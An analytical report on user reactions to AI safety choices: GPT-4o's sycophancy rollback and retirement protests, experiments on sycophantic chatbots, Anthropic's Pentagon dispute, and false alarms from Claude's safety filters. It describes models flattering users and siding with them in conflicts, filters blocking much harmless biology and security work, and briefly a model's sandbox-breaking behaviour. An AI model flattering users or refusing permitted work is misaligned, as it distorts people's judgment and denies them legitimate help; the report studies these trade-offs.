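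The test may well have measured users' first reactions correctly. OpenAI says the test lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy. People may enjoy flattery in one reply but find it annoying after fifty, or they may notice it only when others start posting examples. Users' reactions also reversed in Facebook's experiment with its quality rules, though far more slowly.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the rollback, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when it uses feedback. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as sycophancy and deception even when A/B tests look good. In this case, a badly behaved model failed in the market quickly enough for its developer to withdraw it. But its sycophancy was extreme, and a milder form might never have caused a scandal.

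### Whether people return to a model that agrees with them

The best evidence on milder sycophancy comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how common it is, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but 11 leading models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

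Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how people react. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four such conflicts and read a single reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. The second experiment also varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply. In the third, 800 people had a live, eight-round conversation with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

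The chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for half the participants and as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" for the other half (preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The first, sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as ordinary commercial models do.

The table shows how much higher or lower the sycophantic replies scored than the disapproving ones. The trust scale ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

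| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

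People preferred the replies that took their side, trusted the source of those replies more and were more inclined to use it again. They also became more sure of themselves and less willing to make amends. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest, so many evidently didn't realise it was flattering them. Extra honesty would therefore be hard for users to notice, as most alignment investment is.

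The experiments probably overstate how many users a company would lose by reducing sycophancy. They compared the sycophantic chatbot with one told to condemn the user, whereas a well-behaved assistant might sympathise and still point out the other person's side. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Participants also reported their intentions immediately after a single session, and nobody checked whether they would have come back.

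Even so, disapproval seems to put people off much less than refusals do. In the live chat, disapproval lowered the stated likelihood of using the chatbot again by 0.61 points. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, a flat refusal lowered willingness to use a chatbot again by about 3 points. Both studies used a scale from 1 to 7, but the tasks were different, so the comparison is rough.

GPT-4o's admirers praised its warmth, and the first experiment also varied the tone of the replies, from warm and informal to neutral and machine-like. Tone had no detectable effect on quality ratings or on the likelihood of using the chatbot again, whereas taking the user's side raised both. If the same holds over months of use, a company that makes its model more honest can't make up for the lost agreement just by making it sound friendlier. But a single reply from an unfamiliar chatbot is a poor test of how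 much warmth matters to people who have come to rely on it.

### From removal to retirement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. At the launch event, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days, longer than any other model since the original, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* present the change as a simplification, with one system that switches between models automatically.

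Most users lost GPT-4o immediately. After many users protested, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restored it within days as an option for paying subscribers. The company later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

The second dispute was over a safeguard that OpenAI announced on 2 September in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). The company said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and in OpenAI's tests they followed its safety guidelines more consistently.

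By late September, GPT-4o's users were complaining about the replies they got. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged their "strong reactions" in a statement that the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduced. Turley confirmed that the system could switch models mid-chat, one message at a time, when the subject was sensitive or emotional. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT named the active model only when asked. A subscriber who had chosen GPT-4o and mentioned a bad day could therefore get an answer from a different model without notice.

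On 3 October, OpenAI began sending these messages to an updated version of GPT-5 Instant, a faster model that it had trained to recognise distress. Later that month, it revised its guidelines for model behaviour to discourage language that could foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Some staff disliked GPT-4o for related reasons. In November, an employee who posts as roon called it "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon, according to Wu.

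OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed the model from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), it argued that newer models had what people liked about GPT-4o, with more personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that almost all users had already switched to them. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April (OpenAI, 2026).

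### How many users objected and how many left

Protesters used the hashtag #keep4o on X. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with it from August 2025 to March 2026, in 38 languages. The posts had drawn more than 58 million views but came from only 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten posts each. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so there was roughly one protesting account for every 80,000 users.

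That ratio understates the discontent, since most unhappy customers never post about it and many of those who post use other sites. OpenAI's figure of 0.1% is a better guide to how many people still wanted GPT-4o. With 500 million users, that would be 500,000 people a day, or about 80 for every account in Wu's collection. The true number could be higher, because ChatGPT had grown since April 2025, or lower, because fewer people use it on a given day than in a given week.

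The 0.1% figure also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it. By January 2026, only paying subscribers could select the model, but OpenAI's percentage appears to cover all users. If 5% of users paid (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. The figure also excludes anyone who had already left because of the changes, and those who stayed had to choose GPT-4o over the default. Even 2% is a small minority, but if 500,000 people each paying $20 a month all cancelled, OpenAI would lose $120 million a year.

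Nobody appears to have published how many users cancelled. Protesters circulated petitions, and some threatened to leave. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes one user who wrote, "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini." But signatures and threats are only stated preferences, and people can sign or threaten without giving anything up.

The posts suggest that most protesters wanted to change OpenAI's mind rather than go elsewhere. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Lai, who studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days, also found few accounts of people switching. Lai uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving an organisation) and voice (staying and complaining). Many of these users thought of their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, so no rival could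 offer it to them. As one put it, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." However, people who had moved on had less reason to keep posting, so they would tend to be underrepresented in posts using the hashtag.

ChatGPT's total user numbers show no obvious damage. It had 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and, by Sensor Tower's estimate, 1.1 billion monthly users at the end of May 2026. These figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because a monthly count includes occasional users whom a weekly count can miss. A loss of half a million people would also be too small to detect, at less than 0.05% of 1.1 billion. And anyone who left over GPT-4o's retirement would be hard to tell apart from those who left a few weeks later, during the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

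A group of users too small to show up in a company's user numbers can still get it to reverse a product decision, as happened in August 2025. But the same group can fail once the company has waited six months and most people have stopped using the old product, as was the case in February 2026.

### Caution or the loss of a familiar model

The protesters may have been punishing OpenAI for being cautious, or for taking away something they relied on without asking them. Wu used a language model to sort the posts by the reasons users gave for keeping GPT-4o. About 40% of the classifiable posts included a reason, and each could count towards two categories.

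| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or continuity of the relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

The closest measure of complaints about safeguards, which none of these categories covers directly, is Wu's separate classification of each post's main subject. About 8% of posts were mainly about changes OpenAI made to the model's behaviour, including routing and safety mechanisms. About 7% were mainly about how the company managed the removal, and 15% about how it responded to users and whether they could trust it. Complaints about caution were therefore a real part of the protest, but far from the largest.

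The timing also suggests that losing the model mattered more than the safety measures. The protest began in August, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o but had not yet started routing sensitive conversations. GPT-5 also wasn't stricter in every respect, since its training was meant to replace many refusals with limited answers. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement in February, after smaller revivals, some of them around changes to the models.

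The February protest also suggests that the lack of warning wasn't the main grievance. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that time, yet the protest was larger, presumably because users expected the loss to be permanent.

Lai tested whether the lack of choice turned private disappointment into public protest. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28% against 15%), but any difference in how often they expressed grief or betrayal was within the margin of error. Among the 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% talked about rights, but the sample is small, and saying that a company forced a change is already close to making a claim about rights. Only 72 of the 1,482 posts explicitly described losing a choice, although Lai's word lists missed some that did.

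About 27% of the same posts described a bond with the model, 13% described depending on it for tasks, and some described both. One user who ran a creative business called the sudden removal "a huge blow". Reactions in Japan were similar. A Japanese commenter quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had "cried all morning" and asked for the option to choose the earlier model again.

A third possibility, more troubling for alignment, is that GPT-4o's admirers missed its sycophancy. GPT-5 caused less unhealthy emotional reliance than GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered an improvement, and users may have experienced some of that change as a colder personality. If so, they were partly protesting better alignment, though few people would have described it that way. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) disputes the protesters' claim that the newer models had lost their empathy, and suggests that the protest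 was grief over a replacement. But a model can be just as empathetic while agreeing with its users less often, so this does not rule out that they missed the sycophancy.

The routing of sensitive messages is the hardest part to interpret because it was a safeguard that also overrode a choice people had paid for. OpenAI could measure the two effects separately. If its router scores each message and switches models above some threshold, people whose messages score just above the threshold should be much like those whose messages score just below it. Comparing the two groups' cancellation rates would show the effect of being switched. Repeating the comparison with a notice and an option to switch back would show how much of that effect came from the lack of choice.

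The available evidence suggests that users protested more because they lost a familiar product than because they disliked caution. A company that wants to make its model safer could probably avoid some of the anger by keeping the old version available for a while and telling users when a safeguard switches them to another model. That wouldn't satisfy people who wanted GPT-4o for its agreeableness, and it would keep the less safe model in use for longer.

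### The plan to allow erotica

While OpenAI was making ChatGPT more careful with distressed users, it was planning to relax other limits. In October 2025, Altman announced that the company would "treat adult users like adults" and allow erotica for those who had verified their age. The plan depended on OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages, which it had introduced in most markets by January 2026. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement that month, the company said it was still working towards a version of ChatGPT for over-18s.

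By then the plan had serious opponents. At a meeting in January, one of OpenAI's own advisers warned that the company could be building a "sexy suicide coach", according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by TechCrunch and repeated in Slashdot's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Erotic Mode* (2026). In early March the company postponed the feature to focus on more important work, according to Android Authority. This was the second delay, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

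On 26 March 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had put the feature on hold indefinitely. It wanted to do long-term research into the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding on a product. Some employees doubted that the feature fitted the company's mission of benefiting humanity, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). Investors thought the risk to OpenAI's reputation was large compared with the likely commercial gain. Another concern was that minors might see the material, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*.

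OpenAI was also closing side projects at the time, including its video app Sora, and faced lawsuits from families who blamed ChatGPT for harm to teenagers, including suicides. In September 2026, ChatGPT still restricted erotic content and the feature had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI doesn't appear to have launched it by early December.

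OpenAI kept its restriction on adult content because employees, advisers and investors objected, and a scandal would harm them more than it would an individual user. Lack of user demand was not among the reported reasons. OpenAI had presented the feature as a response to adults who wanted more freedom, and Replika's experience suggests that some people would have valued it highly. Because the feature never launched, nobody can measure how many subscribers it would have attracted or how many parents and businesses it would have put off.

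## Claude's gain in users during its dispute with the Pentagon

An AI company that publicly refuses to allow certain uses of its product can attract people who would never use it in those ways. In late February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and lost its Pentagon contract. Claude's US downloads doubled in two days, and it overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store. ChatGPT regained its lead in daily downloads within a week and passed a billion monthly users that spring. Claude also kept growing, but its growth had begun before the dispute and had several other causes.

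### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's deal

Claude was already running on the Pentagon's classified networks for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

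Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he argued that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement, but he didn't rule out such weapons for the future.

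The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label usually applied to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

OpenAI said it had kept the two limits Anthropic was defending. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists both and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. But OpenAI's contract allows use for "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Anthropic wanted its limits to apply regardless of what the law permitted. A government official said OpenAI and xAI had both accepted a compromise that Anthropic turned down, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the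 Defense Department*.

### The first weekend in the app stores

The app-data firm Sensor Tower published the most detailed figures. The table shows US changes from the previous day, as reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026).

| | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | – | +295% | – |
| ChatGPT one-star reviews | – | +775% | +100% |
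| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |
| Claude in-app revenue | +28% | +25% | – |

Claude's downloads rose over two days to a little more than double Thursday's level. Its in-app purchase revenue rose by 60% over the same period, so some new or existing free users were willing to pay. Claude reached first place in the App Store that Saturday.

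Claude's downloads jumped that Friday, before most people could have heard of OpenAI's deal. ChatGPT's downloads also rose that day and didn't fall until Saturday. Claude therefore seems to have gained from the news about Anthropic before it gained anything from anger at OpenAI.

ChatGPT's losses look smaller over several days than over one. Because its downloads had risen by 14% on the Friday, Sunday's were only about 6% below Thursday's. Its daily users fell by 13% on the Saturday, but the many people who use chatbots for work or study presumably use them less at weekends. By Sunday, it had only 2% fewer daily users than in the previous week.

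The increase in one-star reviews also started from a small number. ChatGPT received just over 5,000 of them on Monday 2 March, 480% more than on Sunday. If all of Lee's figures cover the same reviews, there were about 860 on Sunday, 430 on Saturday and 50 on Friday. Saturday's 775% increase was therefore about 380 extra reviews, for an app with tens of millions of American users.

### What a 295% rise in uninstalls means

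A percentage rise in uninstalls shows how many users left only if we know how many people normally uninstall the app each day. Sensor Tower's public figures don't include that number. The share of users who leave because of an event is

extra share lost = usual daily uninstall rate × proportional rise

Suppose 50 million Americans have the ChatGPT app and 0.1% of them delete it on a normal day (both figures are assumptions). That is 50,000 deletions, and a 295% rise would bring the day's total to 197,500. The extra 147,500 people would be 0.295% of users. If the normal rate were 0.5%, the same rise would mean an extra loss of about 1.5% of users.

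How long the rise in uninstalls lasts matters more than its size on the first day. Uninstalls averaged 200% above normal from 28 February to 3 March, and Sensor Tower later found that the worst week was 9–15 March, also at roughly 200% above average (Huang, 2026, *State of AI 2026*). If uninstalls had stayed at that level for all 16 days from 28 February to 15 March, the extra loss in the example would be 3.2% of users, or 1.6 million people, which is far more than on the first Saturday but still a small minority.

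Deleting the app doesn't always mean leaving ChatGPT, and a few of the people who deleted it may have done so because GPT-4o was retired rather than because of the Pentagon dispute. Huang reports that many people who uninstalled ChatGPT appeared to switch to Claude, but doesn't say how many.

The products' difference in size makes percentages misleading in another way. Worldwide, Claude's daily users rose by 10% on Monday 2 March and ChatGPT's by 3%. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, so if that ratio also holds for daily users, ChatGPT added about 18 times as many people as Claude that day. Most of them were presumably returning after the weekend.

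### After the first week

Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT then led every day until at least Sensor Tower's report in June, though by much less than before March. By mid-March, ChatGPT was also back in first place in the App Store, with Claude second, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store*.

Claude had 245 million monthly users worldwide by the end of May 2026, 452% more than a year earlier, according to Sensor Tower figures in Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). That increase implies about 44 million users in May 2025. Gemini had 662 million users and ChatGPT had 1.1 billion. In the United States, Claude's share rose from 4.4% to nearly 14%.

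Claude's consumer position is much lower by other measures. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 5.4% of all American internet users, including those who use no assistant, would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT. It also quotes an Emarketer analyst who called Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". In Zou's June survey, Claude was the main assistant of 7% of AI users.

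ChatGPT's share of users had been falling fast for a year before Anthropic's refusal. By Apptopia's count, which 9to5Mac cites, its share of daily American users fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.1%. So the dispute may not be the reason ChatGPT's share of users fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026, the month after the dispute began.

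ChatGPT's falling share also doesn't mean that people left it. Sensor Tower gives ChatGPT 46.4% of users, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. Dividing each product's users by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion, so Sensor Tower probably adds up the users of every product and counts a person who uses two products twice. Without the roughly 200 million users that Claude added over the year, the total would be about 2.2 billion, and ChatGPT's share would be about 51% instead of 46% with the same number of users.

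It is unknown whether the people who joined Claude that weekend stayed. Average time on Claude rose by 40 minutes to about 120 minutes per user per month in 2026, whereas it would have fallen if most newcomers had installed the app as a gesture and then ignored it. But heavier use by existing customers could have hidden a large group of inactive newcomers. Anthropic could settle the question by comparing summer retention among people who joined between 28 February and 5 March with retention among those who joined in early February, but it doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

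### Other reasons to choose Claude

Anthropic had been advertising heavily. Its American advertising spending in the first quarter was almost 13 times what it had been a year earlier, and its Super Bowl commercials in February mocked OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude ranked 42nd in the App Store before the commercials aired, entered the top ten on 13 February, two weeks before the dispute came to a head, and stayed there. Lee's data instead put it more than 20 places below first on 22 February. On either account, the advertisements had already lifted Claude a long way.

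The advertisements also make some widely quoted figures hard to interpret. By 2 March, Claude's free active users had grown by more than 60% and its daily sign-ups had quadrupled, but both figures are measured from the start of the year. According to Quartz, an analysis of card payments by about 28 million American consumers found that new subscriptions surged between the first reports of the standoff and Amodei's statement of 26 February. Those subscribers can't have been reacting to his public refusal or to OpenAI's deal, but they may have been reacting to the early reports or the advertisements.

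Some people also left ChatGPT for political reasons rather than to find a safer product. Social media users calling for a boycott pointed to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group supporting Trump, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. An Instagram account called quitGPT gained about 10,000 followers after the news, and a Reddit post urging people to cancel and delete ChatGPT drew 30,000 upvotes. Others shared guides to moving their accounts to Claude. Trump had just called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", which probably made it more appealing to some of his opponents.

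The dispute also gave Anthropic a week of free publicity. Even in May, most Americans in Morning Consult's survey had no opinion of the company. When a brand is that little known, any news coverage might raise its downloads. Gemini's downloads rose by 9% over the same days, compared with a usual daily rise of 2%, although Google had no part in the dispute. This is weak evidence that attention and discontent with ChatGPT mattered apart from Anthropic's limits.

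Switching had also become easier because Anthropic had recently released a tool for importing what another chatbot had learned about a user, which removes one of the main obstacles to leaving. Although the tool wasn't itself a reason to leave ChatGPT, it made people who already had one more likely to switch.

Finally, Claude was improving. Axios describes strong demand from businesses after several product launches, and Huang attributes much of the year's growth to professional users. Better models explain the months of continued growth more plausibly than the dispute does, but they can't explain why downloads jumped on one particular Friday.

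The dispute almost certainly caused most of the jump on the last two days of February, because the advertisements, the import tool and the better models were not specific to those days. It probably caused only a small part of the year's growth, because the whole market was fragmenting. *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) cites Similarweb's finding that ChatGPT's share of web visits fell while Meta AI, Claude, Grok and Perplexity all gained. Grok gained even though xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

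### A limit on someone else

Anthropic's two limits restrict a government. Someone who asks Claude for a recipe, a cover letter or even an offensive joke gets the same answer as before, so users could support the company's stand with no inconvenience beyond switching. A refusal or an age check, by contrast, restricts the user. The surge is therefore evidence that people will reward a company for a principle they share, but it is almost no evidence of whether they will put up with safeguards that inconvenience them.

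The surveillance limit may also have appealed to users' own interests. Users in Zou's experiment most wanted to avoid human review, and a promise not to help the government watch Americans addresses much the same fear. A limit on helping strangers make weapons might have attracted far fewer people.

Users saw Anthropic refuse the Pentagon and OpenAI sign with it a few hours later. They could hardly have compared the two companies' contracts, which confused even specialists. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI's deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*.

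Users did not react to everything Anthropic did about safety, either. In the same month, it dropped its pledge to pause development under certain conditions. That pledge arguably mattered more for alignment than a military contract did, but there is no sign that Claude lost users over the change. The pledge was a technical commitment about future models, and dropping it involved no villain or rival company.

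The backlash may still have improved a safeguard. On 2 March, three days after announcing its deal, OpenAI published new contract language that bars intentional surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources, the loophole Amodei had described. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. OpenAI presented the change as a clarification, but it came during the boycott, on the day Altman admitted that the company had rushed. Without the complaints, OpenAI would have had less reason to reopen a signed contract. Its employees may have pressed for the change as much as its customers did.

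Anthropic may also have been trying to reach people other than consumers. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials suspected Amodei's statement was meant to impress his own staff and engineers at rival companies. If a public stand helps a company recruit and keep researchers, it could benefit the company even if every new user left within a month.

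### The cost in government business

The contract that Anthropic lost and OpenAI replaced was worth up to $200 million. Matching that revenue would take about 830,000 new subscribers, each paying an assumed $20 a month for a year. We don't know whether the dispute brought Claude that many subscribers, but it is conceivable for a product that added some 200 million users in a year.

The supply chain label could cost Anthropic much more than the contract, because it also affects companies that sell to the military. Its legal scope is disputed. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the label covers only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts and leaves most customers unaffected. Yet Anthropic has told the courts that the label cost it billions of dollars in lost business, as Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting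 of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Replacing $2 billion would take more than eight million subscribers for a year. Anthropic's estimate may be high, because it was suing over the label and had reason to stress the damage.

In early March, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and by mid-June it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's other business still grew quickly. The number of customers spending at least $1 million a year more than doubled after February, according to Quartz, so the label didn't cripple the company, though it might have grown faster without it. Anthropic listed the Pentagon among the risks to its business when it filed to sell shares to the public in October (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

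### Where the dispute stands

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts and has won in one of them. In August 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one version of the supply chain risk designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic.

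On 25 September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and found it reasonable to exclude a supplier whose restrictions might cause a model to shut down during a military operation, which implies that a safeguard can itself be a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

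The court had not decided on that request by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks it will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. If the ruling stands, a company that limits what the military may do with its model risks losing its military contract and the business of other military suppliers, even if many consumers approve of those limits.

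## False alarms and business customers at Claude and Gemini

Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon didn't change the answers ordinary customers got, but its cybersecurity and biology filters interrupt people at work. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, these filters blocked many harmless requests, and users complained. Anthropic loosened them several times over the next five months, while its revenue kept growing. Gemini users made similar complaints in August, after Google apparently tightened the app's filters. Neither company has published figures showing how many customers it lost this way.

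### How a filter decides what to block

Classifiers are the filters that check requests to Claude and its replies. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff build one by writing rules that separate allowed from prohibited content, creating training examples that follow the rules, and training the classifier on them. A classifier typically gives each text a score, and the product blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold.

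A classifier makes a false positive, or false alarm, when it blocks something harmless, and a false negative when it lets something harmful through. Some errors are unavoidable because harmless and harmful requests can look the same. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ the vaccine protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A request for help with either might come from a drug company or from someone who wants to poison people.

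Anthropic also causes some false alarms on purpose. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. If a trick gets someone slightly past the filter, they will probably reach only this harmless material. Fable 5 had a much larger safety margin than any earlier Claude model.

### Why most alarms can be false

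Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report realistic error rates in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, where they had Fable 5 assess each of its own conversations for signs of misuse. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

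Suppose that one in every 1,000 conversations is harmful (an invented figure) and that a filter has these error rates. Out of a million conversations, 1,000 are harmful and the filter catches 780 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 9,990. Only 7% of its alarms are correct. The general formula is

share of alarms that are correct = (h × d) ÷ [h × d + (1 − h) × f]

where h is the share of conversations that are harmful, d is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. If one conversation in ten were harmful, 90% of the same filter's alarms would be correct.

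Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row of this table uses the rates from Zhang and colleagues, and the other two rows use invented rates.

| Threshold | Harmful conversations caught | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (catches 60%, flags 0.1% of harmless ones) | 600 | 400 | 999 |
| Middle (catches 78%, flags 1%) | 780 | 220 | 9,990 |
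| Strict (catches 95%, flags 5%) | 950 | 50 | 49,950 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one catches 170 more harmful conversations but also flags 39,960 more harmless ones, or 235 for each additional harmful one caught. That could be a good trade if a missed conversation might help someone make a biological weapon, but a terrible one if it might produce a rude joke. A better classifier can reduce both errors, but building one takes time.

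The self-assessment runs after Claude has replied and helps Anthropic find misuse, so a false alarm doesn't affect the user at that moment. If the same system blocked replies, it would interrupt one in 100 harmless conversations.

### One model sold as two products

Anthropic deals with part of this problem by checking who the customer is. Mythos, the same model as Fable with fewer filters, first went to a small group. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations that do defensive security work or biomedical research can now apply for it through one of two verification programmes.

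Few approved organisations are likely to be attackers, so if Anthropic applied the full filters to them, nearly every alarm would be false. Verification therefore lets Anthropic remove filters where they do the least good and annoy customers the most. But applicants have to identify themselves and wait for approval, which will be easier for a large security firm than for a freelance researcher.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable blocks most biology research and high-risk security work, such as writing code that exploits a flaw. Opus 4.8, an older Claude model, answers the blocked security requests, and Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests. Large business customers outside the security programme can also use Mythos through a product that scans their code for flaws.

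The two products cost the same, so their prices don't show how much customers would pay to avoid the filters. The number of organisations applying for Mythos would be a better clue, although many would apply only because they need the blocked abilities for their work.

### How often Claude's filters misfire

Anthropic has published several figures about Fable's filters since June.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect reported by Anthropic |
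|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked | Filters triggered in under 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | Stricter cybersecurity filter | More false alarms in routine coding (no figure) |
| 7 August | Narrower biology filter | About 85% fewer switches to a weaker model over biology |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | 60% fewer false alarms over cybersecurity |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

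None of these figures is a false-refusal rate, which would require checking how many of the blocked requests were harmless. The 5% figure includes correct blocks and averages over very different users. In June, a biologist might have triggered the filter with almost every question, while a novelist might never have seen it.

The November figure allows a rough estimate of the share of blocks that were false alarms. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If the new safeguards still stop every harmful request that the old ones stopped, at least 55% of Fable 5.1's blocks were false alarms. But a company can also reduce blocks by changing its rules. For example, Fable 5.1 began letting users search source code for vulnerabilities, which Anthropic had previously treated as too risky.

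Biology blocks fell by 85% in August and by about 40% of the remainder in November. Together, these cuts would leave about 9% of the original number (0.15 × 0.6) if people asked the same questions and nothing else changed. Professional biologists gain little from this because Fable still blocks much of their research.

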